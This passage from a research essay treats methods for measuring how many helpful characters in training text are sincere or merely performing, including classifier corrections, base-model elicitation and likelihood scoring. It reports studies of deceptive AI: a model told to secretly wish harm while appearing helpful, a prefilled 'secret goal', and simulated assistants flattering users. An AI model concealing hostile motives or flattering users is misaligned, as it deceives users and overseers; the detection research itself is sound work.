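A team might measure its classifier's error rates on forum threads, where a user's later posts sometimes reveal the motive, and then apply them to the whole corpus. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that this is safe only if the texts within each class are alike in both collections, though the share of each class may differ. This condition probably fails, because sincere and performing helpers on product pages don't write like those on forums.

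Suppose that sellers' warm language fools the classifier more often than anything on forums does.

| | Forums | Product pages |
|---|---|---|
| True sincere share | 80% | 20% |
| True-positive rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False-positive rate | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Labelled sincere | 72% | 64% |
| Corrected with forum rates | 80% | 60% |
| Corrected with each format's own rates | 80% | 20% |

The forum rates triple the estimate for product pages.

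Error rates vary this much in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge whether two smaller models had answered test questions correctly. For one judge on biology questions, the gap between the rates was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models could produce a confident result in favour of the worse one. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a small model caught 33% of the deceptive texts in one dataset and 59% in another. The gap between that rate and the rate at which it wrongly flagged truthful texts was about 0.19 in the first and 0.52 in the second.

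Researchers sometimes have to assume that error rates measured on a calibration set also apply to other data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses such rates to correct its estimates of how often reviewers of scientific papers overlap. Its calibration set has no human–human pairs, and the paper calls the assumption that the rates also apply to those pairs plausible but untested.

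Stratified sampling reduces the problem. The team divides the corpus into groups, such as WebOrganizer's 24 formats, and has people label a random sample of helpers from each. It then corrects the classifier's estimate for each group using that group's error rates, and averages the results, weighted by group size. At 200 helpers per format, this takes 4,800 human labels.

One random sample from the whole corpus would also give the right answer for that corpus, but not for a filtered version. Suppose half of the helpers in the example come from forums and half from product pages, so the true share is 50% and the classifier's overall false-positive rate is 0.56. If a quality filter then raises forums' portion of the helpers to 80% without changing anything within each format, the true share rises to 68%, but correcting with the old overall rates gives only 60%. A team comparing the corpus before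 and after filtering would miss almost half of the change.

The validation sample also needs the same weighting as the final figure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows this for posts on a platform, where errors on widely seen posts count for more. When the share is weighted by tokens, errors on long documents count most. An unweighted sample would then misstate the error rates if motive were harder to judge in a novel than in a short forum reply.

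### Combining machine labels with a human sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe another method, which doesn't require separate error rates. People label a random sample of the corpus, the machine labels everything, and the difference between the two on the sample shows how far off the machine's total is. For a mean, such as the share of helpers who are sincere:

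estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃ᵢ*) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*Xᵢ*) − *Yᵢ*]

Here *f* is the machine's label (1 for sincere, 0 for performing) and *Y* is the human one. The first sum covers the *N* helpers with only a machine label, and the second covers the *n* helpers with both. If the machine labels 60% of the corpus as sincere, and on the sample it labels 60% as sincere where people label 50%, the estimate is 60% − (60% − 50%) = 50%. The 95% interval is:

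estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *Y*) ÷ *n* + variance of *f* ÷ *N*)

Since *N* is enormous for a web corpus, the interval's width depends almost entirely on how consistently the machine's labels match the human ones. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that a constant bias does no harm, because the subtraction removes it.

Good machine labels can save a lot of human work. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used a collection of 1.36 million images to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 189 human labels with the help of a computer-vision model and 449 without it. The savings were smaller in some other tests, such as one on gene expression that took 764 labels instead of 900.

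Using poor machine labels can be worse than using none. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the machine labels by how useful they are. The next table applies the formulas to a corpus that is 50% sincere and gives the approximate number of human labels needed for an interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points.

| Machine labels used | Original method | With PPI++'s weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,070 | 1,070 |
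| True-positive rate 0.8, false-positive rate 0.4 | 1,240 | 890 |
| True-positive rate 0.9, false-positive rate 0.1 | 430 | 380 |

With a classifier as weak as the one in the running example, most of the information still has to come from human labels. Two hundred human labels from a random sample would alone give an interval of about plus or minus 7 points, less than half as wide as the Rogan–Gladen interval from the same number of known cases. The Rogan–Gladen formula is most useful when the error rates come from an earlier study and a new random sample is too expensive, but that is also when the rates are least likely to apply. The newer method can also be stratified. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) fits a separate weight for each group, which helps when the classifier's labels are good for tutorials and bad for blogs.

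All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the people labeling motives are as trusting as the students in Ott and colleagues' study, the corrected share of sincere characters will be too high, and adding more machine labels can't reveal or remove that error.

### Different models and prompts

Two teams using the same codebook and corpus could report different shares because they chose different models. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) had eight language models re-score pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. All eight sets of scores showed that the programme helped, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 when people did the scoring. The choice of model also changed the result of a study of Russian state television. Some models' labels reproduced the original finding that officials were more likely to get credit for good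 economic news, while others suggested that officials were more likely to get the blame for bad news.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested this on a larger scale, with 18 models, 37 labelling tasks and 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest did so for half. A researcher could have made a non-existent effect look statistically significant in 94% of cases by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. A hundred human labels protected better against false findings than 100,000 machine labels. Statistical corrections also helped, but they made researchers miss more real effects.

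The strongest models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are now old. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to repeat labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. All but the oldest agreed with the three human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided people, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or rules. Clearer rules for one task raised agreement among the coders from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance. Human agreement was 0.87 for negative campaigning but no better than chance for emotive rhetoric. Motive is probably closer in difficulty to emotive rhetoric.

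Better models therefore don't remove the need to check the labels, especially for a concept as hard to define as sincerity. The number of cases labeled undeterminable may be especially unstable. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) tried three wordings of a prompt for classifying hospital admissions and found that the share of notes in the catch-all category "other" was 16.6%, 26.2% or 27.8%, depending on the wording. A similar difference in a study of motive would change how many helpers are left out when calculating the sincere share.

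Comparing prompts can also help check the error rates. Suppose a more lenient prompt labels 70% of the helpers in the running example as sincere, with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.5. Its corrected share is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 50%, the same as before. If two prompts gave clearly different shares after correction, at least one set of error rates would be wrong. A team should therefore choose several models and prompts in advance and publish the results from all of them.

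### When both kinds of helper write the same words

The volunteer and the trickster can both write "try another cable". No classifier can tell those two messages apart, so a classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates are equal on messages like these. If both rates are 0.6, the classifier labels 60% of the messages as sincere whether all of the writers are sincere or none are, and the correction formula becomes zero divided by zero.

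Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if sincere and performing helpers could both have produced the same pattern of labels, the true share of sincere ones could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many models and prompts a team uses. Assuming that sincere helpers get at least as many "sincere" labels as performing ones doesn't narrow this range, because the two groups could still get equal numbers.

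Examples of known performers could help if performers sometimes write things that sincere helpers never write. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) discusses a condition of this kind, under which examples of one group are enough to work out its share of a mixture. But the examples have to be representative of the whole group, and performers who confess or get caught probably aren't.

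Without such evidence, a team can report only bounds. Chen and colleagues show how to calculate them from minimum levels of accuracy. In the running example, suppose the team knows from validation only that the true-positive rate is at least 0.8 and the false-positive rate is at most 0.4. The true share is lowest if the classifier labels every sincere helper correctly and the false-positive rate is 0.4, which gives (0.6 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 33%. It is highest if the classifier labels no performing helper as sincere and the true-positive rate is 0.8, which gives 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75%.

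Chen and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. Using labels from three older models, they estimated that between 47% and 74% were toxic. The range widened to between 31% and 79% when they kept only the number of models that labeled each response toxic, and not which models did. Teams should therefore store each model's label separately.

Nakamura and colleagues propose simpler bounds, found by counting all ambiguous texts first as 0 and then as 1. Suppose that 40% of helpers are undeterminable and that the corrected sincere share among the rest is 50%. The clear cases contribute 0.6 × 50% = 30 percentage points, so the sincere share among all helpers is between 30%, if none of the undeterminable helpers are sincere, and 70%, if all of them are. Assuming that between a quarter and three-quarters of them are sincere would narrow the range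 to between 40% and 60%, but nothing in their messages would support that assumption.

To find the ambiguous texts in a large corpus, Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between models and check it against human judgment on a random subset. They recommend treating doubtful cases as ambiguous, because missing an ambiguous text makes the bounds too narrow. The human check is particularly important for motive, because the models may share a bias towards warm wording.

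One could reply that the cases where we can't tell whether a helper is sincere don't matter for training, because a language model learns only from text. If a volunteer and a trickster write identical messages in identical contexts, swapping who wrote which changes neither the training data nor the model. On this view, the relevant quantity is the share of helpers whom the text shows to be sincere.

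The argument is correct for a corpus as a whole, but a coder usually sees only one passage, and other documents may show whether the helper in it is sincere. An affiliate site may disclose its commissions on a separate page. A news report may describe how telephone fraudsters start with sound advice about cables, and a victim may post the full story on a forum. A model trained on these documents could learn to associate unexpected calls offering technical help with fraud, and so treat the caller's first friendly sentence as part of a scam. A helper whom the coder labels undeterminable may therefore be much less ambiguous to the model.

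Given this counter-reply, coders should read more than the passage itself. A team could label the same helpers twice, first from the passage alone and then with the rest of the thread, the writer's other posts and the site's "about" page. If the extra context reduced the undeterminable fraction from 40% to 25%, and the share among the determinable helpers stayed at 50%, the bounds would narrow from 30–70% to 37.5–62.5%. But coders can't search an entire corpus for every clue, and a model may not connect clues scattered across millions of documents, so the fraction undeterminable to the coders could be higher or lower than the fraction undeterminable to the model.

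## Sampling helpful characters from base models and coding them

Researchers can study what a base model learned from the corpus instead of reading the corpus itself. They give the model the opening of a text, have it write the rest many times, and label the characters who appear. This method, called elicitation, works even when a developer keeps the corpus secret, as long as the base model is public. It can also draw on scattered clues that coders reading the corpus would miss.

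No published study appears to have sampled helpful characters from a base model and coded their motives. Two experiments come close. One coded the jobs and traits of speakers who describe themselves, and the other sorted simulated conversations with AI assistants by theme.

### The procedure

Elicitation has four steps:

1. Choose an opening in which someone is about to help, without giving the reason.
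2. Sample many continuations at temperature 1.
3. Code the helper in each continuation.
4. Repeat with other openings.

An opening might be: "Nora's laptop had been dead since Friday. When Sam heard, he said he would come and look at it." In one continuation, Sam knows Nora has an essay due. In another, he runs a repair shop and wants a customer. In a third, he copies her photographs.

Samples follow the model's own probabilities only at temperature 1. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the next word decides Sam's motive, and the model gives 60% to a word that makes him sincere and 40% to one that makes him a performer. Sam is then sincere in 60% of samples at temperature 1, 69% at 0.5, and nearly 100% near 0.

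A finished assistant would be a poor choice for this work. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, treat a base model as a mixture of speakers:

p(text | context) = sum over speakers of p(speaker | context) × p(text | speaker, context)

Sampling a continuation from a base model is like drawing a speaker who fits the context, then words that speaker might write. Post-training makes the speaker's personality largely the same in every context. In tests on five collections of conversations, base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, while the post-trained versions predicted their own far better. These tests measure wording, so a base model could pass them and still produce speakers with hidden motives in the wrong proportions.

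The first step in coding is to check that the continuation makes sense and contains a helper. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* used one language-model judge to score a trait in base-model text and another to score coherence, so that a rambling character isn't counted as a bad one. Coders can then apply the motive codebook proposed earlier and check their agreement in the same way. They should also report how many samples they discarded. If the coherence judge rejects untidy forum posts more often than polished sales copy, the remaining samples will contain too many sellers.

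Kang and colleagues' "tandem" method for dealing with incoherent text carries a similar risk. It samples several candidate replies from a base model and has a post-trained model choose one. This gave the best combination of accuracy and variety in their tests, but if the post-trained model tends to choose pleasant characters, the share of sincere characters in the sample would change.

### Speakers who describe their purpose

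In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used most of this procedure to find out what the Assistant inherits from pretraining. They first had post-trained models answer 240 questions, both normally and while playing 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. They then subtracted the models' average internal activity in the roles from their average activity as the Assistant to get the Assistant axis, the direction mentioned earlier.

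The researchers then steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B by adding this direction, at various strengths, to the models' internal activity as they generated text. The models completed three openings about the speaker's purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to" and "I exist to") and two about the speaker's traits ("I would describe myself as" and "People would say I am"). The researchers sampled 400 completions of up to 512 tokens for each opening and steering strength.

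Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded the completions in two stages. It first summarised each one in a few words, because the answers varied widely. The researchers used these summaries to choose ten high-level labels for purpose and ten for traits, which Claude applied in the second stage. The model gave each purpose completion one label and each trait completion up to three.

Steering towards the Assistant produced more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. Speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Other changes differed between the models. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's mentioned creativity and curiosity less often.

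None of the labels records why a speaker helps. The table shows how a sincere helper and a performing one could share a label. The examples in its last two columns are invented.

| Label | Covers | Possible sincere helper | Possible performing helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Therapists, counsellors, hypnotherapists | A counsellor who worries about a client | A hypnotherapist who only wants to sell more sessions |
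| Professional | Lawyers, consultants, sales staff | An adviser who talks a client out of a bad purchase | An adviser who recommends whatever pays most |
| Relational | Parents, friends, dating profiles | A parent who sits up with a sick child | Someone who claims to love helping others in order to get a date |
| Agreeableness | "Kind", "caring", "helpful" | A volunteer describing what they enjoy | A salesperson's online profile |

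The openings also affect which characters appear. "My job is to" leads into a description of an occupation, so it should produce many paid helpers from any model. The openings stayed the same while the steering changed, so this doesn't undermine the steering result. But the share of professionals among the completions is weak evidence of their share in the corpus. Estimates of that share should also use only the unsteered completions, since steering deliberately alters the model's probabilities.

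A self-description is weak evidence of motive. Lu and colleagues compared another judge's ratings of harmful answers with a person's on 200 samples and found 91.6% agreement, but they describe no such check of the base-model labels.

### Simulated conversations with AI assistants

The other experiment elicited AI characters. It appears in *What is the Base Model Simulation of Human AI-Assistant Conversation?*, a post by bodry on the forum LessWrong. The base version of DeepSeek v3.1 was given a single opening sentence, "The following is a conversation between a Human and Claude-5." Other runs replaced "Claude-5" with "GPT-5" or "Grok-5". None of these assistants existed when the model's training data ended in July 2024, so it couldn't copy a transcript of any of them.

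bodry sampled 50 continuations for each name at temperature 1, with a limit of 2,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarised each one and labelled the simulated assistant aligned, misaligned or unclear. Claude 4 Sonnet then read the summaries and flagged samples for bodry to review, such as those with claims of superhuman intelligence or an abusive user.

Many samples were incoherent, and a few turned into stories or excerpts from papers. The coherent ones usually began by describing the assistant, sometimes in the style of a press release. The post groups the conversations into nine kinds:

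- simple questions and answers
- conversations in which the "human" is clearly another language model
- vague or pseudo-scientific questions, which the assistant tends to praise
- discussions of whether the assistant is conscious or generally intelligent
- open role-play
- villains who behave as they would in a film
- writing exercises
- descriptions of images
- emotional support

The samples of emotional support worried bodry most. In one, a user is upset because a friend called them a climate activist, and GPT-5 replies with steady sympathy after promising that it is "always here to listen". In another, GPT-5 gives general advice about finding purpose, and the user accepts all of it with unlikely enthusiasm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had labelled the character in the first sample as aligned, which is one reason bodry ignored its labels.

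The comforter could be a friend who cares or a product designed to keep people talking. The description before the conversation may help a coder distinguish them. If that description resembles a company's demonstration, the grateful user and the warm replies could both be advertising. Even so, a coder may have trouble deciding whether a fictional AI cares about anyone, so many of these characters would probably be undeterminable.

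bodry describes the post as a shallow investigation and doesn't count the samples of each kind. Emotional support and talk of consciousness reportedly appeared mainly with GPT-5, but this could be partly due to chance. With 50 samples, a measured share of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and discarding incoherent samples widens it. Since bodry published the full transcripts, other researchers could easily recode them for motive.

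### Continuing the scene to reveal a motive

Most elicited scenes would end before showing why the helper helped. A researcher with a base model can generate more text, unlike a coder working from a web page. Nobody appears to have tested the extension proposed below on motive.

Suppose a sampled scene ends with Sam fixing the laptop and Nora finishing her essay. The researcher adds "That night Sam wrote in his diary:" and samples again. Sam might write that Nora looked relieved and that the battery needs another check next week, or he might write that she still hasn't noticed the missing photographs. The researcher could instead continue the scene to a moment when no one is watching Sam, or when helping no longer brings him any reward.

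Because the first scene doesn't settle Sam's motive, the researcher should sample many endings for it. If 14 of 20 diaries show that he cares and 6 show that he doesn't, the scene counts as 70% sincere. Averaging these percentages over all scenes gives a sincere share that includes ambiguous scenes, which coders of real text would have to leave out.

Kang and colleagues explain how to keep a character consistent in such a sequence. A short description fits many people, so two separate continuations may give the character incompatible traits. To find out how the Sam of a particular diary behaves when unobserved, the researcher must keep that diary in the context when sampling the next scene.

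Survey researchers already label simulated people in a similar way. *Anamnesis* (2026) describes having base models answer interview questions to produce long life stories. A language model then reads each story and labels the person's demographic group by answering a multiple-choice question. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024), which introduced the approach, one interview starts with "Tell me about yourself" and later asks about household income and ethnic group. A question about why Sam came over would take less work than a diary, but it would reveal less about how he behaves.

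*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* uses another prompt format, which describes a character called Alex and then poses a situation that starts with "If Alex...". The descriptions state the trait outright because the aim was to produce cruel or kind characters. To measure motive, a researcher would describe only Alex's helpful act and end the prompt with "If Alex knew that no one would ever find out who had helped,".

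The diary has two weaknesses. Writers often include one to expose a secret, so its appearance may make a hidden motive more likely. Diaries also have their own conventions, which a model may follow regardless of who is supposed to be writing. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked a small post-trained model 25 times to write a diary entry as itself, and 24 entries described a human day, with walks by a river and waking to birdsong. A base model could likewise give Sam a thoughtful, affectionate diary because many diaries are like that.

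Researchers could measure both problems with scenes that state the motive in advance. They might write 100 scenes in which Sam plainly wants only the photographs, have the model continue each to the diary, and show coders only the diary. If the coders label Sam sincere in 30 scenes, the false-positive rate is 0.3. A matching set of scenes with a sincere Sam would give the true-positive rate, and the correction for classifier errors could then use both rates. Comparing the diary with other endings, including a plain "The next morning,", would show how much the choice of ending affects the result.

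### Why an elicited share is not a corpus share

Even if every sample is coded correctly, the share of helpers who are sincere can be very different in the samples than in the corpus, because some openings are more likely to introduce a performing helper than a sincere one. For example, a text that begins "A man rang to say there was a problem with her laptop, and offered to fix it" is probably about a fraud.

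Suppose that 80% of the helpers in a corpus are sincere, and that an opening is ten times as likely to introduce a performing helper as a sincere one. If it introduces 1% of the sincere helpers and 10% of the performing ones, then out of 1,000 helpers it introduces 8 of the 800 sincere ones and 20 of the 200 performing ones. A model that has learned these proportions will produce a sincere helper in 8 of every 28 samples, or about 29%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

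P(sincere | opening) = (0.8 × 0.01) ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.29

An opening with the opposite preference would give 98%. More samples don't help, because they only make the answer for that opening more precise.

In terms of odds, the relationship is:

odds among samples = odds in the corpus × [P(opening | sincere) ÷ P(opening | performing)]

If researchers knew the last ratio, they could divide the sample odds by it to recover the sincere share of the corpus. Here the sample odds are 0.4 to 1 and the ratio is 1/10, so the corpus odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. But measuring the ratio requires knowing how often the opening appears with each kind of helper across the whole corpus, which is about as hard as measuring the sincere share directly. Guessing the ratio doesn't work well either. A researcher who thought the opening favoured performers by a factor of 5 would estimate 67%, and one who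 thought the factor was 20 would estimate 89%.

The survey method in *Anamnesis* avoids a similar problem by choosing life stories so that their demographic mix matches a target population. A census can supply the target for age or ethnic group, but no census records helpers' motives.

A better solution is to draw the openings from the corpus itself. Researchers could randomly select passages in which someone is about to help, cut each one off before the help begins, and sample continuations from a base model. Common situations would then supply more openings than rare ones. The table gives an invented example.

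| Kind of opening | Share of helpers in the corpus | Sincere share among samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sales page | 70% | 20% |
| Forum thread | 20% | 90% |
| Short story | 10% | 60% |

The average is 57% if each kind gets equal weight and 38% if each is weighted by how often it occurs. The second figure is the corpus share if the model has learned the proportions correctly. A researcher who has these passages also has their real continuations and could code those instead. Coding both would show whether the model reproduces the motives in its training text, which may be the best use of elicitation when the corpus is public.

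When the corpus is secret, researchers can sample from the model without writing an opening. Many base models have a marker for the start of a document, and a well-calibrated model given only that marker writes each kind of document about as often as it occurred in training, counting repeated copies. Most of these documents will contain no helper. If 1 in 20 has a helper with a classifiable motive, finding 400 such helpers requires about 8,000 documents. This method requires more documents than a carefully chosen opening would, but it avoids the bias the opening would introduce. The remaining uncertainty comes from the model, whose output may become less like the training text as a document gets longer, or may give too much weight to text from late in training.

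### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes to an opening can affect the result as much as the characters' actual frequency does. In a study of where models' claims about their own consciousness come from, Šekrst put ten questions about inner life to OLMo 2, a 1-billion-parameter base model, using five framings and sampling 25 continuations for each combination. At the end of pretraining, the continuations denied an inner life 41% of the time after a plain question, 54% when the prompt had just said that the system had none, and 10% when the prompt asked what had produced a sentence claiming one. The range across framings was never less than about 32 points from the first billion tokens of training onwards.

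If openings strongly affect sincerity, researchers who use only one could find mostly sincere helpers or mostly performers in the same model, depending on the opening. They should therefore add more openings before they sample more continuations of each. Suppose the sincere share varies between openings with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average over 10 openings then has a margin of error of at least 12 points, no matter how many continuations each receives. With 100 openings, that minimum falls to about 4 points.

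Finished models' answers can also depend heavily on wording. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese chat model, claimed to be Claude in 4 of 10 runs without a system prompt. According to the same post, another researcher found that most such claims came from a single phrasing of the question. A team that happened to use that phrasing would greatly overestimate how often the model makes the claim.

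An opening that presupposes a hidden motive is especially risky. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its "secret goal". Because the opening required a goal, the model supplied one, making paperclips, which is a standard example from writing about dangerous AI. An opening like "Sam had his own reasons for helping" would probably produce schemers in the same way.

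A team can limit its own influence by fixing the openings in advance. Šekrst tested 40 prompts on a small set of samples, froze them before the main runs, and kept the ones that gave unexpected results. The coding rules also need to be fixed in advance. When Šekrst changed the order in which an automatic classifier checked its categories, about a fifth of the labels changed.

### Chatbot transcripts in the training text

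Recent corpora contain conversations with released assistants, so a base model may produce helpful characters by copying those assistants. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that the developers trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek then trained that base model on another 839 billion tokens, including additional long documents, to make the v3.1 base model.

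The samples in bodry's experiment show signs of such copying. One simulated GPT-5 says it has no feelings because it is an AI language model, and one simulated Claude says Anthropic created it to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". These lines closely resemble what earlier assistants said after post-training. Such characters should not count as evidence about human helpers, because their warmth comes partly from the rewards developers gave to earlier models. They still belong in a measure of what the new model learned.

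bodry also concludes from the conversations between two language models that the internet must contain a lot of them. Bayes' rule makes this doubtful. The opening names an AI, so it is much more likely to introduce a conversation between AIs than a random web page would be. Even a small number of such transcripts in the corpus could therefore supply many of the samples.

Šekrst's counts suggest that copying depends mainly on whether the opening mentions an AI. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a corpus of 383 billion tokens that predates the spread of chatbots. It occurs about 730 times in Dolma, a newer corpus, or 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the dialogues used to post-train OLMo 2, it occurs 2,664 times per billion tokens.

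Pythia-410M, a base model trained on the Pile, almost always wrote as a human when asked about its consciousness, for example as someone discussing meditation. Only 62 of its 42,500 continuations contained a first-person claim to be an AI, and all 62 were accidental. After a plain question, OLMo 2's base model spoke as an AI in only 0.8% of continuations, although Šekrst had expected it to do so by default because its training text included chatbot transcripts. Of all its first-person claims to be an AI, 74% came after an opening that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot.

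Openings about people like Nora and Sam may therefore avoid most of the copying. But the evidence is limited, because both models are small and Dolma only approximates OLMo 2's training text. Counting disclaimers also misses chatbot answers that people posted under their own names after removing the telltale phrases, so a forum volunteer in a newer model's samples could speak exactly like an assistant without mentioning AI.

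A researcher could look for this influence by sampling the same forum scene with 2009 and 2024 dates in the opening and comparing the helpers. An opening such as "Posted on 14 March 2009" should make chatbot writing much less likely. In one of bodry's samples, the model itself set a conversation with GPT-5 in 2017, and the resulting character was curt, claimed to be conscious and said that it had no real opinion of humans. A single sample is weak evidence, however, and forum habits also changed between 2009 and 2024 for other reasons. Running the same comparison on a model trained before chatbots became common would help separate those changes from the effect of chatbot writing, because that model could have learned only the changes in human writing.

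## Reading motive from a base model's probabilities and activations

Researchers can give a base model existing text instead of having it write new characters. As the model reads, it assigns a probability to each token and produces activations, the numbers that represent the text inside the network. Both may contain information about a motive that the author never states. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) found such information in the probabilities, though only for text that language models had written. Using the method on people's writing is still a proposal.

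### Scoring an answer under two descriptions of its author

Amram calls the method persona-header likelihood evaluation (PHLE). It starts with a question and an answer by an author whose motive is in doubt. The researcher writes two short descriptions of the author, called headers, and puts each one above the same question and answer. If header A describes the author better than header B, the base model should find the answer more probable after A. The score for an answer *x* to a question *q* is:

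Λ(*x*) = log P(*x* | header A, *q*) − log P(*x* | header B, *q*)

A positive score favours A. The score includes only the tokens of the answer. The method needs no training or labelled examples. Since one answer is usually weak evidence, the researcher adds up the scores of many answers by the same author.

Suppose header A describes a forum member who wants strangers' laptops to work, and header B describes one who wants only to climb the forum's rankings. A reply has a log-probability of −41.2 after A and −41.7 after B, so its score is +0.5. Two more replies by the same member score −0.3 and +0.6, for a total of +0.8. Taken at face value, the three replies together are *e*^0.8, or about 2.2, times as probable after A as after B.

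### Answers from a secretly hostile helper

The test that came closest to measuring sincerity used Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a small post-trained model. Amram had it answer 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. It answered once with no special instructions and once with a hidden instruction that gave it a secret desire to harm the user, but said that the situation offered no opportunity to do so and that it should act helpful, harmless and honest. With the hidden instruction, the model is an extreme example of a performing helper, because it gives sound advice despite the hostile motive in its instructions.

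Amram then removed every answer containing a word such as "secret" or "revenge", and every answer that a language-model judge flagged as harmful or unlike an ordinary assistant's. This left about 1,030 of the 1,200 answers in each condition. Amram read many of them and found it very hard to see any hidden intention.

The results are given as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUC is the probability that 30 random answers from the hostile author get a higher total score than 30 random answers from the other author. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The base model reached 0.94. Amram also showed two finished models both instructions and asked which one the author had received. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48, and Olmo Instruct, which had written the answers, scored 0.36, so it was wrong more often than right.

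A difference between the two sets might show only that one author had a secret. Amram therefore compared the hostile author with one who had similar instructions but secretly wanted to become the user's closest friend. The base model separated these two with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4.1. In one pair of answers, the user asks about a group member who did little work. The hostile author suggests talking to that person privately, and the friendly author suggests raising it politely with the team. The scores favored the correct author for both answers, though most readers would probably see both as ordinary advice.

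The signal also carries over between model families. The base version of Qwen2.5 separated Olmo's hostile answers from its normal ones with an AUC of 0.82. Qwen's post-trained version reached only 0.61, even when given the exact hidden instruction. Amram speculates that base models can detect each other's signals because they learned from similar text, and that a model with a secret wish to harm may imitate how certain characters in that text write. If so, base models have learned something about how characters who wish harm write when they behave well.

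For a single answer, the AUC is only 0.62. Many weak clues can still add up. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and the answers are independent, then:

AUC for *k* answers = Φ(√*k* × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one answer))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.62, the formula predicts 0.83 for 10 answers and 0.95 for 30, close to the measured 0.80 and 0.94. PHLE therefore works much better for an author with a long record than for a single comment.

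### What the score responds to

Some of Amram's other results suggest that PHLE may detect something less specific than motive. A header that mentioned only "a hidden intention" separated hostile answers from normal ones just as well as the specific header did. But it also separated normal answers from those of a model that openly expressed a love of owls and had no hidden intention. Amram concludes that this header mostly detects the presence of some special instruction.

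Broad descriptions of the motive did worse. When one header mentioned a hidden harmful intention and the other a hidden benevolent one, the AUC for the hostile and friendly authors fell from 0.88 to 0.56 on Olmo, barely above chance. The AUC was 0.79 when Amram repeated the experiment with Qwen as both author and base model. "Cares about the reader" and "doesn't care about the reader" are about as broad, so a sincerity test would probably need more specific headers, such as wanting commission on a particular product.

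Amram also trained new copies of Olmo on the filtered answers, without any hidden instruction. The copies trained on the hostile author's answers were no more harmful than the others, but PHLE still separated their answers from the others' with an AUC of 0.94. A writer can evidently pick up the marks of a motive without acting on it. For example, a support agent who learned the job from a caring colleague might write like that colleague while mostly waiting for the shift to end.

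The raw scores also overstate the odds. Suppose 30 answers have a total of +15 in favour of the hostile author over the normal one. Taken at face value, that total means odds of about 3.3 million to one. Amram fitted a curve to totals from answers with known authors, and on that curve the same total gives odds of only about two to one. When the hostile author is compared with the friendly one, it gives about 109 to one. Researchers can therefore learn little from a raw total until they have calibrated the scores for that pair of headers and that kind of author.

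### Applying PHLE to people who help

A study of human helpers could begin with forum members who have each written at least 30 replies. The headers would describe the same forum, expertise and polite tone, and differ only in why the member helps. If expertise also varied, a header about a generous retired engineer might make the replies more probable than one about a salesperson would, just because the replies are technical.

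Even among well-matched headers, a base model may score one higher regardless of the writer's motive. In a test with six possible instructions, Amram left out a header describing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant because the base model scored it above the others for any assistant's text. A header describing a sincere writer could have the same advantage for all polite writing. Researchers could subtract a constant advantage, but only after measuring it on replies by people with known motives.

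Those people are hard to find. Amram's author was a language model, so Amram could calibrate the scores by giving it each instruction in turn and collecting new answers. A forum volunteer can't take on greed as a motive and write the same replies again, and an actor imitating a motive might write differently from someone who has it. Reusing a calibration fitted to other text is also risky, since corrections fitted to one model family's answers were badly wrong for the other's.

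Most helpers in a crawl will not have 30 linked replies. Researchers could still estimate the share for a whole group from its average score, much as they correct a classifier's raw count:

sincere share = (group average − performing average) ÷ (sincere average − performing average)

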